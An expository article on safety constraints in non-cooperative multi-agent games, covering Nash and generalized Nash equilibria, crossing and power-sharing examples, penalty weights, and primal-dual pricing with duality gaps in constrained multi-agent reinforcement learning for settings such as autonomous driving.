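# Safety constraints in non-cooperative multi-agent games

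## How a game with a safety constraint is set up

A non-cooperative game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called players, who each choose a strategy to serve their own objective and cannot make binding agreements with one another. Engineers use such models for cars that share a road or users who share a communication link, sometimes to predict what the agents will do and sometimes to design rules that lead them to act acceptably. Some outcomes in these settings are dangerous, so the model needs a safety constraint, which is a condition, such as "no two vehicles collide", that separates tolerable outcomes from the rest. Unlike a single robot in an empty hall, a car on a shared road cannot satisfy this condition alone, because whether two cars collide depends on both of them.

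### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Most of the vocabulary goes back to the mathematician John Nash. A finite game, as Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, set it out, has n players, a finite list of pure strategies for each of them, and a payoff function for each that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A pure strategy is one definite way of playing, such as "go" or "wait". A strategy profile is one strategy for every player, taken together. Payoffs attach to whole profiles, which is why a player cannot simply look up its best strategy in advance. By "non-cooperative" Nash meant that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. (Engineers often write costs to minimize where Nash wrote payoffs to maximize. The only difference is a minus sign.)

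Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and the payoff becomes an expected payoff. Each player draws a strategy independently of the others. In many engineering games, players choose a speed, a steering angle or a trajectory from a continuum instead of a list, and the definitions below apply unchanged.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff when the strategies of all the others stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, with $u_i$ for player i's payoff and $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's strategies, a profile $s^*$ is an equilibrium if

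$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player i and every strategy $s_i$ that i could use instead. The test covers one deviation at a time, and only payoffs enter into it. If a dangerous profile pays each player well enough, it passes.

Every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. Nash (1950) proved this in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. Nash mapped each profile to the set of profiles that counter it. He showed that each of these sets is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and that the map has a closed graph (a continuity condition). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some profile counters itself, which makes it an equilibrium. The whole argument takes place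 in the product of the players' strategy spaces, where any strategy of player 1 can be combined with any strategy of player 2.

Games differ in how much the players' interests conflict. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) describes a zero-sum game as one in which two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so they have nothing to coordinate on.

In a general-sum game, the payoffs can add up to any total, so players can gain together or lose together. Traffic is an example. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* that merging and crossing an intersection are not zero-sum, because both drivers can benefit.

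A potential game has a single function of the strategy profile, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. Any profile that maximizes the potential is therefore an equilibrium, which makes these games much easier to solve than most.

### What counts as safe

Control engineers define safety through a set of states. A system's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and the joint state of several agents combines all their positions, speeds and so on. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the definition in the form most of the field uses. A system is safe with respect to a set S of joint states if every trajectory that begins in S stays there, meaning that the joint state x(t) lies in S for all times t ≥ 0. For collision avoidance, S contains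 the joint states in which every two agents i and j are more than a distance $r_s$ apart, or $\|p_i - p_j\| > r_s$, where $p_i$ is the position of agent i.

Safety means only that something bad never happens, so ten cars with their engines off satisfy the definition forever. Garg and colleagues therefore list reaching a goal as a separate kind of requirement, called a liveness property. In a game, the players' objectives fill this role, and they conflict with the safety constraint because the quickest route to a car's destination usually runs close to the edge of S.

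Some constraints concern only one agent. A robot can tell from its own position whether it is about to hit a wall, and from its own speedometer whether it is speeding. Garg and colleagues call such properties local. They call collision avoidance between robots a global property, because checking it requires the joint state. Game theorists call this a coupled constraint, meaning that whether it is satisfied depends on the choices of several players. Staying in radio contact is a less obvious example. If three robots stand in a line and the two at the ends are too far apart to reach each other directly, those two lose contact when the middle one drives off, even though neither has moved.

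The highway model in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) has both individual and shared constraints. Each car has its own lower and upper limits on speed and acceleration, which it can satisfy without considering the other cars. Two shared rules require cars in the same lane to keep a minimum gap and forbid cars that are side by side in adjacent lanes from swapping lanes at the same moment. The model assumes that each car's cost function depends only on how far the car is from its preferred speed and lane, how hard it accelerates, and how often it changes lanes. The two safety rules are therefore the only link between the cars' decisions, and without them each car could solve its own planning problem separately.

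Many coupled constraints are also shared, meaning that they are the same for all players, so if one player violates a shared constraint, every player does. "No collision" is shared because if one car collides with another, the other also collides with it. A rule about following distance may not be shared. If one driver requires 30 metres and the other 10, a gap of 20 metres violates only the first driver's rule. A modeller can still turn the two rules into a shared constraint by requiring that both hold for everyone. Käfer and colleagues, who let the required gap differ from car to car, do this by collecting all the rules into one joint feasible set, which is the set of strategy profiles that satisfy all constraints.

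Games with realistic vehicles can have many such constraints. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) models a merge in which every car wants to reach the left lane and make progress. The model covers each car with two circles and requires circles on different cars to stay a minimum distance apart. One solved example has eight cars, which form 28 pairs. Each pair of cars has four pairs of circles, so there are 112 distance conditions at every time step. The conditions are also non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two safe plans can be unsafe. For example, a car can safely merge ahead of another car or behind it, but the average of the two plans puts one car on top of the other.

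### How strict the constraint is

"The cars must not collide" can mean several things once it becomes mathematics. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, grade the possibilities by strength. Let $c_k$ be a number that measures the constraint at time step k, with $c_k \le 0$ when it holds. For two cars, $c_k$ could be the required distance minus the actual one. From weakest to strongest, the requirements are:

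| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Penalty | $c_k \le \epsilon$ with $\epsilon \ge 0$, and a charge in the objective that grows with $\epsilon$ |
| Bound on expected cost | $E\left[\sum_k c_k\right] \le d$ |
| Bound on probability | $\Pr(c_k \le 0) \ge p$ at every step k |
| Certainty at every step | $c_k \le 0$ at every step k |

If safety is enforced only by a penalty, an agent will still violate the constraint when the gain outweighs the penalty. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that adding safety to the objective as a weighted term requires tuning the weights and still does not guarantee that the constraint holds.

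The bound on expected cost is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Because the formula adds up the costs of all the steps, a negative $c_k$ at one step can offset a positive one at another. If $c_k$ is the shortfall in distance, for example, a long stretch of generous spacing can make up for a crash. Researchers can avoid this by setting the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The bound then limits the expected number of violations, but d = 0.001 per trip still permits an average of one crash per thousand trips, indefinitely.

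How much safety a probability bound provides depends on whether it applies to each step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step. If each step is safe with probability p = 0.999 and the risks are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter variant that limits the probability that the system ever fails, as a mission planner would do for a spacecraft landing.

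Only the last row is a hard constraint, which must hold in every outcome and at every moment, even when that lowers payoffs. Everything weaker is a soft constraint, which an agent may break for a penalty or which must hold only on average or with high probability. (Brunke and colleagues use "soft" more narrowly, for the first two rows.) Torque limits on a robot arm are a standard example of a hard constraint, since exceeding them once can wreck the hardware, and Kushwaha and colleagues also treat the minimum distance between cars as a hard constraint. Brunke and colleagues stress that any guarantee depends on the assumptions in the problem's formulation, so even a hard constraint is guaranteed only for the dynamics and disturbances included in the model.

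Real systems often treat safety as both a constraint and a preference. Naidja and colleagues tested a self-driving Renault Zoé against a human driver at an intersection without traffic lights, on a track near Versailles. Their model includes a shared inequality that every feasible pair of trajectories must satisfy, and a safety term in each car's cost function that is weighed against comfort and travel time. A safe run on the track therefore does not show which of the two kept the cars apart.

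### The crossing game

Two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. Each either goes or waits. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes gets a payoff of 3 and the car that waits gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −L, where L can be any positive number, however large.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −L, −L | 3, 1 |
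| **Car 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each cell lists car 1's payoff first. Games like this are common in teaching. The course notes *Correlated equilibrium*, for example, use −100 as the payoff for a crash.

If car 2 waits, car 1 gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so it goes. If car 2 goes, car 1 gets −L by going and 1 by waiting, so it waits. The game is symmetric, so each car's best response is the opposite of what the other does, and the two pure-strategy equilibria are (go, wait) and (wait, go). The game is also a potential game. One potential function is 0 at (wait, wait), 3 at each equilibrium and 2 − L at (go, go), where the cars crash. When one car switches its action, this function changes by the same amount as that car's payoff.

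Both pure equilibria, (go, wait) and (wait, go), are safe. The outcome (wait, wait) is also safe, but it is not an equilibrium, since either car would rather go. If car 1 plays its part in (go, wait) while car 2 plays its part in (wait, go), both cars go and they crash. The crossing game is therefore not solvable in Nash's sense, which requires that players can combine their strategies from different equilibria and always reach another equilibrium. The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where both cars sometimes go at once. How often they do depends on L.

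Suppose now that the crash, (go, go), is forbidden instead of penalized. Three of the four profiles remain: (go, wait), (wait, go) and (wait, wait). We cannot get exactly these three by giving each car its own list of permitted strategies and allowing every combination. Since (go, wait) is safe, "go" has to be on car 1's list, and since (wait, go) is safe, "go" has to be on car 2's. The combinations then include (go, go). The safe profiles therefore do not form a product of separate strategy sets, which is the structure Nash's 1950 proof assumes.

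Nash's proof breaks down in the crossing game. At (wait, wait), which is safe, each car's best response is to go, and either car can safely go alone. Nash's map combines the two responses, giving (go, go), which is outside the safe set. A fixed-point theorem for maps from a set into itself therefore no longer applies. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gets around this obstacle in a far more general setting by having players respond one after another. The crossing game still has safe equilibria, but without a general guarantee, games too large to check by hand need another argument.

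Mixed strategies don't fix these problems. If car 1 goes with probability p and car 2 independently goes with probability q, they crash with probability pq, which is zero only if p = 0 or q = 0. The safe set is therefore two adjacent edges of a square, which is not convex either. For example, the midpoint between the two pure equilibria is p = q = 1/2, where the cars crash one time in four. To guarantee a limit on the crash probability through its own choice of p, car 1 must make p small enough to meet the limit even if car 2 always goes.

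A designer can always shrink the safe set until it is a product of separate action sets, one for each player. Here, the two ways to do this without excluding more safe outcomes than necessary are to forbid car 1 from going or to forbid car 2 from going. A stop sign does this. It turns the coupled constraint into a local one, but someone outside the game has to decide in advance which car yields.

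Some theorists have doubted whether a model with coupled constraints is a game at all. The survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) quotes the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, who wrote in 1954 that in a game each player's payoff depends on everyone's strategies, but the set of strategies it can choose from does not depend on the other players. The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that a player with a coupled constraint must know the others' strategies to know what it is allowed to do, and they must likewise know its strategy. He called such a model a pseudo-game, useful for proving theorems. Facchinei and Kanzow find this view too narrow, because these models describe real situations well and help in designing rules, and because some mechanism may exist that makes the players satisfy the constraints. They concede that players who choose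 simultaneously will not satisfy a joint constraint by chance. That concession may be minor for an economist, but it is serious when a violation means a collision, because safety then depends on the mechanism and the model has to include it.

### The sharing game

Crossing is all or nothing. Many shared limits are matters of degree, and for these a second small game is more useful. It comes from Facchinei and Kanzow's survey, with one addition. Two players choose amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, both at least 0, and face the costs

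$$(x_1 - 1)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

together with the shared limit $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. One can think of two users who load the same power line, which overheats when the total exceeds 1. Player 1 would ideally like to draw 1 and player 2 would like to draw 1/2. Together that makes 3/2, more than the line can carry.

Neither player's cost depends on the other's amount, so the limit is the only link between them, as on Käfer and colleagues' highway. The feasible set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is convex, unlike the safe set of the crossing game with mixed strategies, but it is again not a product of separate sets for the two players, because either player can choose an amount of 1 but they can't both do so at once. Nash's map fails here too, because from (0, 0) each player's best feasible response is its own ideal amount, and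 the two ideal amounts together overload the line.

The requirement that amounts cannot be negative is an addition to the original example. With it, if player 2 draws 1.2, player 1 cannot bring the total back to 1 even by drawing nothing. Jordan and Kamgarpour point to this as a practical problem with safety constraints in general, since violations by some players can leave the others with no feasible response. Without the requirement, player 1 could always compensate by drawing a negative amount, which works algebraically but is not possible with a power line.

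The obvious way to adapt Nash's idea is to look for a generalized Nash equilibrium, a feasible profile from which no player can gain by a change that keeps its own constraints satisfied. Any such profile is safe because the definition requires it to be feasible. The definition does not specify how players reach the profile or whether they stay safe on the way. Research on these questions is recent and active. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) gives rules by which players adjust their decisions over time. It proves that the decisions never leave the coupled constraint set once they are inside it, and that they come to rest exactly at a generalized Nash equilibrium. Both results depend on building safety into the adjustment process as well as its end point, and on each player following the prescribed rules. It is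 much less clear whether an equilibrium concept by itself can guarantee a coupled hard constraint among agents who each pursue their own objective.

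## Penalties and prices in the payoffs

The simplest way to write a safety constraint into a game is to subtract a penalty from the players' payoffs whenever the constraint fails. Every strategy profile stays available, including the dangerous ones. This makes the model an ordinary game again, in which each player has its own fixed set of strategies. Nash's existence proof then applies if the game is finite, and the standard algorithms work. The crossing game already has this form, with L as the penalty for a crash, so we can use it to see how much safety a given penalty produces.

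### Finite penalties in the crossing game

Both pure equilibria of the crossing game are safe at any positive L, but the mixed equilibrium is not. Suppose car 2 goes with probability q. Car 1 then expects $3(1-q) - Lq$ from going and $q$ from waiting. A car has a reason to randomize only if both actions pay the same, so

$$3(1-q) - Lq = q, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{3}{4+L}.$$

The game is symmetric, so car 1 goes with the same probability, and the two cars crash with probability $9/(4+L)^2$.

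| L | Each car goes | Crash | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 96 | 3% | 0.09% | 94.09% |
| 996 | 0.3% | 0.0009% | 99.4% |

No finite penalty L brings the crash probability to zero. If car 2 never went, car 1 would always go, and the cars would no longer be in the mixed equilibrium. A higher penalty also makes the cars worse off, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for each other. Each car's expected payoff equals q, which is 0.25 at L = 8 and 0.03 at L = 96, whereas even the car that yields in a pure equilibrium gets 1.

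The mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium in which the two cars behave alike. This matters when they meet once, run the same software and see the same scene, because they then have no way to decide which one should yield. The mixed equilibrium is unstable, however. If car 2 goes slightly less often than 3/(4+L), car 1 does best by always going, so small errors push the cars away from it. Sensible drivers might therefore settle on a pure equilibrium if they had a way to decide who yields.

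To get the crash probability down to one in a billion, L has to be about 95,000. A value that large is manageable in a payoff table but is a bigger problem for a car that learns from experience. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car that learns to overtake. Its reward is between −1 and 1 on an ordinary run and −r after an accident. Accidents that happen with probability p lower the expected reward by pr. If pr is negligible, the car may learn to accept accidents in exchange for completing more overtakes. To hold p to one in a billion, the designer has to set r far above a billion.

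Such a penalty makes the rewards extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if an accident has probability $p$ and penalty $r$, the variance of the reward grows roughly as $pr^2$. With $p$ at one in a billion and $r$ at ten billion, the variance is about 100 billion, while rewards between −1 and 1 have a variance of at most 1. The learner also needs a billion runs on average to see one accident. They conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learning process. In their design, the car learns only preferences, such as its desired speed and which vehicles to let through. A planner that does not learn then picks a trajectory subject to fixed safety rules.

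### Infinite penalties

With two cars, setting the penalty L to infinity leaves only the two safe pure equilibria. If both cars go with positive probability, each expects a payoff of minus infinity, and either can avoid that by always waiting.

With three cars, an infinite penalty for collisions does not rule out an equilibrium in which cars collide. Suppose the crossing has room for one car at a time, and any collision gives all three cars a payoff of minus infinity. If all three go and one of them switches to waiting, the other two still collide, so the car that switched still gets minus infinity. No car gains by changing only its own action, so "all go" is a Nash equilibrium, though a weak one because a car would lose nothing by switching.

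A finite penalty L does not help if every car receives it for any collision, because when all cars go, one that switches to waiting still gets the same payoff. Penalizing only the cars that collide does help, since a car can then avoid the penalty by waiting, but the constraint is no longer shared. A generalized Nash equilibrium must satisfy the constraint, which rules out "all go" whatever the payoffs.

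Infinite penalties also make every nonzero risk of a crash equally bad. A one-in-a-billion chance of a crash and a certain crash both have an expected payoff of minus infinity. If every available action carries some risk, a car has no reason under this model to choose the safest one.

### Squared and linear penalties

In the sharing game, the players' ideal amounts, 1 and 1/2, add up to more than the power line's limit of 1. Let $v = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ be the overload. Suppose first that each player pays $rv^2$ whenever v is positive. Each player then draws power up to the point where a little more would save it exactly as much as it adds to its penalty:

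$$2(1 - x_1) = 2rv, \qquad 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_2\right) = 2rv.$$

Hence $x_1 = 1 - rv$ and $x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - rv$. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives $v = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2rv$, so

$$v = \frac{1}{2(1+2r)}.$$

The overload is 1/6 at r = 1 and about 0.0025 at r = 100. It never reaches zero, because the marginal penalty, $2rv$, approaches zero as the players approach the limit.

A designer can prevent this overload with a safety margin. If the penalty starts at a total of 0.99 instead of 1, then with r = 100 the players stop at about 0.9925, which the line can carry. But the designer has to know the players' actual costs to make the margin large enough.

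Now suppose that each player's penalty is $wv$ instead. As long as the line is overloaded, player 1 chooses $x_1 = 1 - w/2$ and player 2 chooses $x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - w/2$, which leaves an overload of $\tfrac{1}{2} - w$. The overload is gone once $w$ reaches $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A linear penalty keeps the same slope as the overload shrinks to zero, so a finite weight can outweigh whatever a player would gain by exceeding the limit.

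Optimization theorists call a penalty exact if, above some finite weight, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. For games, this means the Nash equilibria of the penalized game are the generalized Nash equilibria of the original. In *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Ba and Pang (2018) find that the linear penalty in the sharing game is exact from weight 1. At weights between 1/2 and 1, the line is safe, but the penalized game has only some of the equilibria that the hard limit allows.

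### Finding the right weight

The threshold depends on what the players want. Suppose both cost functions in the sharing game are ten times as steep, $10(x_1 - 1)^2$ and $10(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, because both players need the power more than the designer thought. The weight at which the overload disappears rises from 1/2 to 5. If the designer had chosen w = 1, twice the old threshold, the players would draw 0.95 and 0.45, an overload of 0.4. With no penalty, the overload would be 0.5. The designer would get no warning of this from the penalized game, which has an equilibrium whether or not the weight is large enough.

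Under Ba and Pang's general formula, a weight is sufficient if it exceeds the steepest slope of any player's cost divided by the slowest rate at which the penalty term grows as a player moves away from its feasible set. The formula assumes that each player always has a feasible response, whatever the others do, which is not true in the sharing game.

Without that assumption, some linear penalties fail at every weight. In an example by Ba and Pang, two players each pick a number between 0 and 4, and each wants its own number to be as large as possible. They share three limits:

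$$x_1 + x_2 \le 2, \qquad 2x_1 - x_2 \le 2, \qquad 2x_2 - x_1 \le 2.$$

Each player pays ρ times the sum of the three excesses. The profile (2, 2) exceeds the first limit by 2 and meets the other two exactly. If player 1 lowers its number by a small amount ε, the first excess falls by ε, but the third rises from zero to ε. The total penalty stays the same, so player 1 loses ε. Raising its number by ε would gain it ε but add 3ρε to the penalty. The same holds for player 2, so for any ρ above 1/3, however large, (2, 2) is an equilibrium that breaks the constraint.

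The players are stuck in much the same way as the three cars. If both lowered their numbers by ε, the total excess would fall by 2ε, but neither can reduce it alone.

Ba and Pang solve the problem by replacing the sum of the excesses with the square root of the sum of their squares. Near (2, 2), the small new excess in the third limit then has almost no effect, and player 1 gains by lowering its number whenever ρ is above 1. They show that this penalty is exact in the example, so the form of a penalty matters as well as its size. The plain sum also works if the players cannot choose numbers that appear in no safe profile, which here means cutting both ranges to [0, 4/3].

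Facchinei and Kanzow (2009), in *Penalty Methods for the Solution of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, call the choice of penalty weights one of the main difficulties of exact penalization and propose a procedure that sets them automatically. After each solver step, the procedure checks every player whose constraints are violated and doubles that player's weight if the slope of the player's cost is too large compared with the slope of its penalty. If the doubling eventually stops, any point the solver converges to is a generalized Nash equilibrium. If some weights grow without bound while the solver's iterates stay bounded, the procedure can end at a point where a player still violates a constraint but cannot reduce the violation by changing only its own strategy.

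This removes the guesswork for someone who computes an equilibrium in advance. It helps less when setting charges for real agents, because the procedure uses the slopes of their cost functions and raises a weight only after a violation. On the road, such a violation would be a collision rather than just a bad intermediate result in a computation.

### Adjustable prices

A Lagrange multiplier is the price per unit of violation that replaces a constraint in an optimization problem. Primal-dual methods start from a guess at this price, let the agents respond, and then raise it if they exceed the limit or lower it if they have room to spare. These methods avoid the need to tune fixed weights by hand. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), such tuning can be as hard as solving the learning problem, even for an expert, because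 there is no simple relation between a weight and the behaviour it produces.

The constraint in this work is usually soft, a limit on expected total cost. The setting is usually a Markov game, in which players move through a sequence of states and their joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, study Markov games that have a potential function Φ. They prove that a joint policy π that maximizes Φ(π) within the cost limit is an equilibrium of the constrained game.

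Write $V^c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost, α for the limit and λ for the price. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \Phi(\pi) + \lambda\,(\alpha - V^c(\pi)).$$

There are two problems to solve with it, which differ only in the order of the two operations:

$$P^* = \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda), \qquad D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda).$$

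The primal problem, with value P\*, is equivalent to the original one. If π breaks the limit, a large enough λ makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily negative, so the maximum always falls on a policy within the limit. The dual problem, with value D\*, fixes λ first and lets the agents respond to it. This is much more convenient because, for any given λ, the agents face an ordinary potential game with λ times the cost subtracted from each reward. D\* is never smaller than P\*. If the two are equal (strong duality), a search over λ finds the right value. Otherwise there is a duality gap, and the search leads to a value that no permitted policy attains.

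### A game in which no price works

Alatur and colleagues give a counterexample with two agents, two actions each and a single state. Both agents receive the same reward, so they are not even in conflict:

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1: second action** | 2 | 4 |

The cost is 1 if both choose the second action and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may not exceed 1/2.

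Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 independently choose the second action. The expected reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$, and the limit requires $pq \le 1/2$. For a given value of pq, the reward is highest when p and q are equal. The best choice is $p = q = \sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, which gives $P^* = 4.5 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.09.

In the dual problem, for a fixed price λ, the Lagrangian is linear in p for fixed q and linear in q for fixed p, so some pair of definite actions maximizes it. The Lagrangian equals $3 + \lambda/2$ if both agents choose the first action and $4 - \lambda/2$ if both choose the second. The two mismatched pairs always give a lower value than both choosing the first. The larger of the two expressions is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 1, so D\* = 3.5.

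At that price, the agents have two best responses. They can both choose the first action, which has no cost and earns 3, less than they could get by randomizing. Or they can both choose the second action, which earns 4 but has an expected cost of 1, twice the limit. A primal-dual method could return either, and the agents have no reason to prefer the permitted one.

The missing 0.41 arises because the agents randomize independently. If both saw the same coin flip and chose the first action on heads and the second on tails, they would earn an expected reward of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, the dual value, at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. When each agent instead chooses the second action independently with probability 0.71, they choose different actions about 41 percent of the time. With the expected cost fixed at 1/2, each mismatch replaces a pair of first actions and lowers the reward by 1, so the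 gap equals the probability of a mismatch.

The coin flip meets the limit only on average, and the agents incur the cost half the time. If the limit were 0, making this a hard constraint, the best permitted reward would be 3, and any price of at least 1 would lower the dual value to 3, closing the gap. But at prices between 1 and 2, the forbidden pair would give each agent $4 - \lambda$, which is more than the 2 an agent gets by switching alone. Two agents who learn separately could therefore still settle on the forbidden pair, even though both would prefer the permitted one.

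The same failure can occur in larger games. Alatur and colleagues let two agents move through a 4-by-4 grid towards a common target, with a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of collisions. Under one of the policies that solve the dual problem, the agents always collide once, which is ten times the limit. Under the paper's alternative method, in which agents take turns improving their policies, they collide with probability 0.1.

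### Why a single agent has no gap

Paternain and colleagues prove that a problem with a single decision-maker has no gap (strong duality holds) under two mild conditions: rewards are bounded, and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Expected rewards and expected costs are linear in these frequencies. The set of achievable frequencies is convex: for any two policies, a third one achieves the average of their frequencies. The constrained problem is therefore equivalent to a linear program, and linear programs of this kind have no gap. In the counterexample, one agent in control of both actions could flip the coin.

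Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this argument fails with several agents because the frequencies that independent agents can achieve do not form a convex set. If the agents act independently, the probability of each pair of actions must be the product of the agents' separate probabilities. With the coin flip, each agent chooses the second action half the time, so the product is 1/4, but both choose it together half the time. For agents with a common reward, Chen and colleagues show that there is a duality gap exactly when every optimal joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their randomness.

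They also show that running a primal-dual method for more iterations shrinks the bound on the constraint violation, but only down to a remainder proportional to the gap. In one of their examples, the gap is 3/4, and every policy the method produces breaks the constraints, even when each step is computed exactly.

Strong duality can fail even with one agent. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which the agent does not know exactly how its environment responds and has to satisfy the constraint in the worst case. The gap shrinks to zero when the uncertainty does.

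If independence is the problem, the agents can share a source of randomness, such as a mediator who recommends an action to each. Finite prices can then be exact, at least for some constraints. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) puts a price on what players could gain by ignoring a mediator's recommendations. Above some finite price, the solutions are exactly the best recommendation schemes that every player is willing to obey.

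Agents can also coordinate by varying their policies over time. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) proposes a method in which agents solve the game at the current price, simulate it to measure their costs, update the price and repeat. The equilibrium is the whole sequence of policies, not any single one. In the two-agent counterexample, agents could similarly alternate between both choosing the first action and both choosing the second, for an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of 1/2. A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, extends the approach to agents with separate constraints and a separate price for each. Such sequences suit an energy budget better than a rule against collisions, since alternating agents would break the rule every second round.

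In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues study games with several agents in an uncertain environment. They solve an easier version of the problem by adjusting prices, and prove that the result is an exact equilibrium of the original whenever the simplification loses nothing.

### Why engineers use penalties anyway

Penalties require no new equilibrium theory or special solver. They also work when the constraint cannot be satisfied. If player 2 in the sharing game draws 1.2, a linear penalty with a weight of 2 or more still leads player 1 to draw nothing, which keeps the overload on the line as small as player 1 can make it. A car that can no longer avoid every collision needs a similar way to rank bad outcomes.

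Primal-dual methods also scale to many agents. In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023), Ying, Zhang and colleagues have each agent in a network learn only from the states and actions of nearby agents. If agents affect each other less the further apart they are, the resulting error shrinks exponentially as the communication radius grows. Ying and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, and report that it works in numerical experiments. They do not aim for the best safe policy because finding it is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

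The primal-dual method has performed well in experiments in cooperative settings, where the agents share an objective. An early example is *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which agents with a common cost learn a joint policy while the algorithm adjusts a price for each constraint. Alatur and colleagues describe its results as good but note that it lacks theoretical guarantees. Chen and colleagues compare the primal-dual method with the main alternative, which uses no prices and instead corrects whichever constraint currently fails. In one of their examples, the primal-dual method finds the best policy in a single iteration, while the alternative never satisfies the constraint from certain starting points.

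Fixed penalties remain in use too. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving with RICS-Assisted MEC* (2025) trains a system for connected self-driving cars and replaces the reward with a negative number whenever a car's state violates a constraint. The paper describes this number only as "sufficiently large". Its stated purpose is to make the algorithm discard invalid options quickly and so learn faster, which a penalty can do well without being exact.

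Good results in cooperative experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the counterexample of Alatur and colleagues shows that the gap can arise even when agents share a reward. In that counterexample, the two solutions to the dual problem look equally good at the price of 1, but one has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 1. A designer who uses prices can at least measure the final policy's expected cost directly before deploying it.

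## Generalized Nash equilibrium and when it exists

A generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) must satisfy the constraints whatever the payoffs, whereas a penalty only makes dangerous profiles less attractive. Nash's existence theorem does not cover GNEs, but several other theorems establish existence under different assumptions about the constraints. Safety constraints often violate those assumptions.

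### Origins in economics

Gérard Debreu introduced the generalized Nash equilibrium in 1952, two years after Nash's existence proof. In 1954 he and Kenneth Arrow used it, under the name "abstract economy", to prove that a competitive market has prices at which supply and demand balance. They added a player who sets the prices, so that what each consumer can afford depends on that player's choice. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2025) lists later applications of the model, including telecommunications, cloud computing and gas networks.

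In 1965, J. B. Rosen studied games in which all players face a common constraint, such as a rule against collisions. Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, point out that Rosen took this constraint as given rather than deriving it from limits on the individual players.

### The definition

Let $K_i(x_{-i})$ be the set of strategies that satisfy player i's constraints when the other players choose $x_{-i}$. These are player i's feasible replies. A profile $x^*$ is a GNE if every $x_i^*$ lies in $K_i(x_{-i}^*)$ and

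$$u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } x_i \in K_i(x_{-i}^*).$$

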